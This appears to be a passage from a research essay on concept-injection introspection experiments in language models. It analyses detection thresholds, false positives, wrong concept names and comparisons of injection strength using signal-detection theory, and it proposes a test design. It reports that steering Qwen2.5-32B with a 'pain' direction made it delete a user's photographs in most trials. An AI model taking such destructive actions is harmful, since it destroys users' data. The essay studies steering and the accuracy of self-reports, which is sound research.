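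Williamson's argument about feeling cold concerns cases close to the point where a condition stops holding. If the condition is that someone has injected a concept into a language model, that point is strength 0, so the argument implies only that the model can't know about the very weakest injections. It implies nothing about the detection threshold unless the question is about that strength, for example whether an injection is stronger than a reference set at the threshold.

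If the usual question is taken literally, a model that has detected nothing is truthful when it answers "no", even if a concept was injected. Its denial would be false only if it had detected the injection internally. Researchers have no agreed measure of internal detection apart from the model's reply, so they can't locate the boundary between truthful and false denials.

### Two questions about the same injections

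A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the question matters. Suppose that an injection of strength α leaves evidence that varies normally from trial to trial, with mean α and standard deviation 1. The language model says yes when the evidence exceeds 2.33, so

P(yes) = Φ(α − 2.33)

where Φ again converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The detection threshold is about 2.33, and the false-positive rate is 1%. The table shows how often the replies are wrong if they answer the usual question, and how often the same replies would be wrong if they answered the question "Is the injection stronger than 2.33?"

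| Strength | "Yes" replies | Errors on "Is there an injection?" | Errors on "Is it stronger than 2.33?" | Two replies differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 9% | 17% |
| 1.33 | 16% | 84% | 16% | 27% |
| 2.33 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.33 | 84% | 16% | 16% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 9% |

On the usual question, errors decline steadily as injections get stronger, rather than peaking at the threshold. The model misses 91% of injections at strength 1, 50% at the threshold and 5% at strength 4. Only the inconsistency of its replies peaks at the threshold. If p is the probability of a "yes", two replies to the same injection differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The last column gives this probability.

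Misreports cluster around an injection strength of 2.33. They occur on 16% of trials one unit above or below it, but on only 1% at strength 0. This pattern depends on an unbiased criterion, meaning that the model starts to say yes at the strength where "yes" becomes correct. If it required evidence of 3.33 before saying yes, it would misreport 84% of injections just above 2.33 and 16% of those just below.

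Errors are generally most common between the strength at which the correct answer changes and the strength at which the model's answer changes. For the usual question, this range runs from 0 to 2.33. A more lenient criterion would narrow the range but increase false reports. With a criterion of 0.5, the model would miss only 31% of injections at strength 1, but it would also report an injection on 31% of control trials.

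### How sampling affects inconsistency

Experimenters partly control how inconsistent the replies are, because they choose how the model picks its words. A setting called temperature, T, determines how often it picks a less likely word. If the reply depends on a single choice between "yes" and "no", and D is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/T))

With D = 1, the model outputs "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 81% at 0.7. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the more likely word, so repeating a trial gives the same reply.

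The injection studies use different sampling settings. Lindsey used a temperature of 1 in the systematic comparisons, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (the eight-model study) used 0. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* used 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely words that together had a probability of 80%. Under those settings, a single choice between "yes" and "no" could vary only while the two logits were within about 1 of each other.

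The same model could therefore give mixed answers over a wide range of strengths in one laboratory and switch abruptly from "no" to "yes" in another. To measure how much its evidence varies, researchers would have to change something the model processes, such as the sentence that receives the injection, and read the probability of "yes" directly.

### Misses at weak and strong injections

In the clearest published curve, the miss rate of Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell steadily from 100% at strength 0.5 to 6% at strength 2, with no peak near the threshold. The simple model predicts this shape for the usual question.

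Such a decline doesn't prove detection, however. When Hahami and colleagues injected concepts at layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy measured against the model's baseline rose from 59.5% at strength 1 to 94.1% at strength 2, but a general bias toward answering "yes" produced the whole pattern.

Models without special training also miss many injections at the strengths that work best, and Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". At Qwen3-235B's best layer, about 46% of coherent replies did not claim detection, averaged over all strengths.

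The published averages don't rule out a narrow range of uncertain strengths for each concept, because some concepts, perhaps including those that Gemma3-27B never reported, may have higher thresholds than others. If all concepts shared a threshold and the best strength were well above it, a narrow range could not explain these misses.

Some misses are hard to attribute to a threshold. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a "pain" direction that other researchers had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. Ferrara tested four strengths, with the added vector 30% to 150% as long as a typical residual stream vector. The models then had to classify the change as pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

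Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with three wordings of the question, for a total of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. The model never named pain in 35 of them, and in the other, Llama at the highest dose named it in 4 of 120 trials. When given only the text it had written under the injection, without the vector, Llama named pain in 3 of 120. Keeping the vector on during the question and answer made little difference. At the 60% dose, no version of any model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials.

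Inside the models, a linear probe separated the injected pain from the neighbouring concept of sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100%. After a little extra training, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reported the pain correctly on every held-out task. The injected pain also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

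The activations differ clearly between the two cases, so these misses don't look like failures to tell apart nearly identical cases. The threshold could still lie above the highest dose. In 8 of 120 trials at that dose, with one wording, Llama signalled some change when it did not do so from the text alone, and the reverse never happened. But such a threshold would reflect how the model turns its activations into a report, since the activations already contain clear evidence at much lower doses.

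### Rare false positives

At strength 0, the only possible error on the usual question is a false positive. None of the control trials in the table produced one. Lindsey ran those trials on Claude, and Lederman and Mahowald ran them on the other two models. If the true false-positive rate is f, the probability of no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

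| Model | False positives | Upper limit on the true rate | Lowest compatible criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 of 100 | about 3% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 50 | about 6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 of 30 | about 10% | 1.3 |

The last column gives the distance, in standard deviations, between the criterion and the average evidence on control trials, assuming normal noise. The limit for Qwen is loose, but other studies also found few false positives. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a rate of 0% across diverse prompts. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, each of the unmodified Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave false positives on less than 1% of the 120 control trials for each wording, which means at most one.

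False positives are rare at strength 0, while models deny most weak injections. A strict criterion for reporting an injection would produce this asymmetry, because it reduces false claims but makes the model miss more injections. If the model had an unbiased criterion and couldn't tell very weak injections from none, it would make both kinds of error about equally often near strength 0.

The false positives that "Trial 30" triggered in Gemma3-27B also have little to do with closeness to a threshold, because the injection strength was 0 regardless of the trial number.

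### Wrong names and default guesses

A model may correctly report an injection but name the wrong concept. Such misreports can be close to the injected concept in meaning, as well as close to the detection threshold. If the model recognised injected concepts imprecisely, it should confuse satellites with rockets more often than with bread.

Lederman and Mahowald found no such pattern. Of Qwen3-235B's 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple" and 6.0% were "dog". "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses were not related in meaning to the injected concepts. They tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected words, and in Qwen this remained true after Lederman and Mahowald removed every "apple".

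They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guesses a default word. Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". With the injection prompt but no vector, the probability of "apple" was at most 0.014% in every layer, so the prompt alone does not explain the guesses.

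On injection trials, the out-of-place word that replaced "Ok." was the name of the injected concept. This hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, it raised the rate of correct names by up to 17.7 percentage points and the detection rate by up to 11.4 points. The paper presents this as evidence that models detect an injection and identify its content in different ways.

Researchers disagree about whether detection ignores content. *Latent Introspection* presents evidence for a content-sensitive mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald object that its experiments do not clearly distinguish the model recognizing the concept from the vector directly making the model more likely to say the word.

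The default guesses could be more common at some strengths than at others, even if they are unrelated to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald's main analysis pools the wrong guesses from all strengths, so it can't show whether "apple" is especially common near the threshold.

The closest evidence compares concepts injected into Gemma3-27B at a single strength. When the model reported an injection, it gave a wrong name less often for the concepts it detected most reliably than for those it rarely detected. The strength was presumably well above the detection thresholds of the first group and below those of the second. Wrong names therefore seem to become rarer when the strength is well above a concept's threshold, but two groups are too few to show whether they peak near the threshold.

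Ferrara trained models to report some injected states and then tested them on others. The models reported many of the new states as "nothing" and gave most of the rest the label of a similar state from training. Imprecise recognition would cause this kind of error, but so would training on only a fixed set of labels.

### Comparing two injections

The closest existing test of the second question in the worked example comes from Hahami and colleagues, who asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. For each layer and pair of strengths, they collected 600 judgements, using ten concepts and 30 pairs of sentences, each pair shown in both orders.

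At layer 3, where the model was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, it was right 73% of the time for 2 and 6. In a comparison of this kind, signal-detection theory gives

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ now compares the two injections with each other. The √2 appears because both injections contribute noise. An accuracy of 83% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35.

If the evidence grew in proportion to strength, halving the difference between the two injections from 4 to 2 would halve d′ and raise the error rate from 17% to about 32%. At a difference of 1, the error rate would be about 41%, and it would approach 50% as the strengths became equal. Errors would therefore cluster around equal strengths, the point at which the other sentence becomes the correct answer.

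The lower accuracy for strengths 3 and 5 fits this prediction, but accuracy was also ten points lower for 2 and 6 than for 3 and 7. Both pairs differ by 4, so the model should have judged them equally well. If ratios mattered, as they often do in human perception, 2 and 6 should have been easier. The evidence may grow faster at higher strengths. The result could also depend on which concepts were chosen, since there were only ten.

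Hahami and colleagues made the criterion unbiased by subtracting the preference the model showed without an injection for one sentence number over the other. The 83% therefore measures how the injections shifted the logits, and the model's actual answers may have been less accurate.

The experiment is also a limited test of clustering because it includes only two differences in strength, 2 and 4, and compares each injection with another injection instead of with the detection threshold. Llama 3.1 8B also has no clear detection threshold, because its answers to the yes-or-no question show only a general shift. For late injections, accuracy was no better than chance, so the model had no usable sense of strength whose errors could cluster.

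### Ratings instead of yes or no

A numerical rating could show how an injection affects a model's report even when the injection is too weak to turn a "no" into a "yes". *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) asked eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. Each rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit.

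They then steered the models along each state's direction. Moving from negative to positive steering raised the average ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. The ratings changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Graded reports can therefore respond to an injected direction.

The rating was more closely associated with the state the question asked about than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Asking for a rating also changed the state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply changed it by the same amount. In a test near a boundary, the question could therefore move a model from one side to the other before it answers.

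In their main steering experiment, Martorell and Bianchi compared ratings at only three settings (negative, none and positive). Three settings can reveal a trend, but not the strength at which ratings are least reliable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites an earlier version of their study for self-reports over a series of doses, and a series is closer to what a test of clustering needs.

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) uses a series of injection strengths in digital twins, which are language models that simulate the answers of particular people. The experimenters injected directions for gratitude and for lack of control, and used a manipulation check to measure whether each had its intended effect. The score changed steadily with strength for both directions, but at the highest strength only 72% of outputs for gratitude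 and 77% for lack of control were usable.

A steady change in a score shows that the injection has a graded effect, but it doesn't show how accurate the reports are. No one has established which score would be correct for a given strength, so a particular score can't be judged too high or too low. Comparing two injections avoids this problem because the experimenter knows which one is stronger.

### How to test for clustering

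None of the injection studies described above directly tests whether misreports cluster around a threshold. They use too few strengths or too few trials per concept, or they ask a question whose correct answer doesn't change at the threshold. A direct test would need many trials per concept, at closely spaced strengths around a reference the model can use.

Researchers could measure the detection threshold for one concept, then inject the concept into a sentence at that strength. They would inject the same concept into a second sentence, either at the threshold strength or at one of four strengths above it or four below, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% away. The researchers would then ask the model which injection was stronger. As in Hahami and colleagues' experiment, they would swap the strengths between the sentences to cancel any preference for one position. Trials with equal strengths would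 have no correct answer, but they would reveal any remaining bias.

About 100 comparisons per strength would be enough to see a fairly broad cluster. In the worked example, the error rate is 31% half a unit from the reference and 16% one unit away, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors with 100 trials at each strength. Twenty concepts would require 18,000 comparisons, or 36,000 runs if each comparison is repeated with the strengths swapped, which is as many as Hahami and colleagues used.

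The researchers should also repeat the test with a stronger reference. If the model judges relative strength, its errors should move with the reference. But if it were answering "Is this injection stronger than 4?" and still said yes whenever its evidence exceeded 2.33, it would be wrong for about 75% of injections at strength 3, and its errors would lie between the old threshold and the new reference.

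Unusable replies also need a separate count, because they can create or hide a small peak. In one set of experiments in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, 11.1% of replies were unusable in control runs and 14.4% after an intervention. In the largest set, the overall d′ was 0.004 when unusable replies were left out, as originally reported, and −0.122 when they were counted as showing no detection.

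Even a clear cluster of errors would not confirm the margin-for-error principle, since noise alone would produce one. The confidence version of Williamson's argument depends instead on whether confidence changes gradually between neighbouring injection strengths or jumps at the boundary, which the same experiment could measure.

In a standard transformer, the logits change continuously with injection strength. If the probability of "yes" is a fair measure of the model's confidence, then confidence can rise steeply but not jump. Models such as Qwen3-235B are a possible exception, because they send each token through only some of their sub-networks, and a tiny change in the activations can alter which ones they use. Measuring the probability of "yes" at closely spaced strengths would show how steep the rise is in either kind of model.
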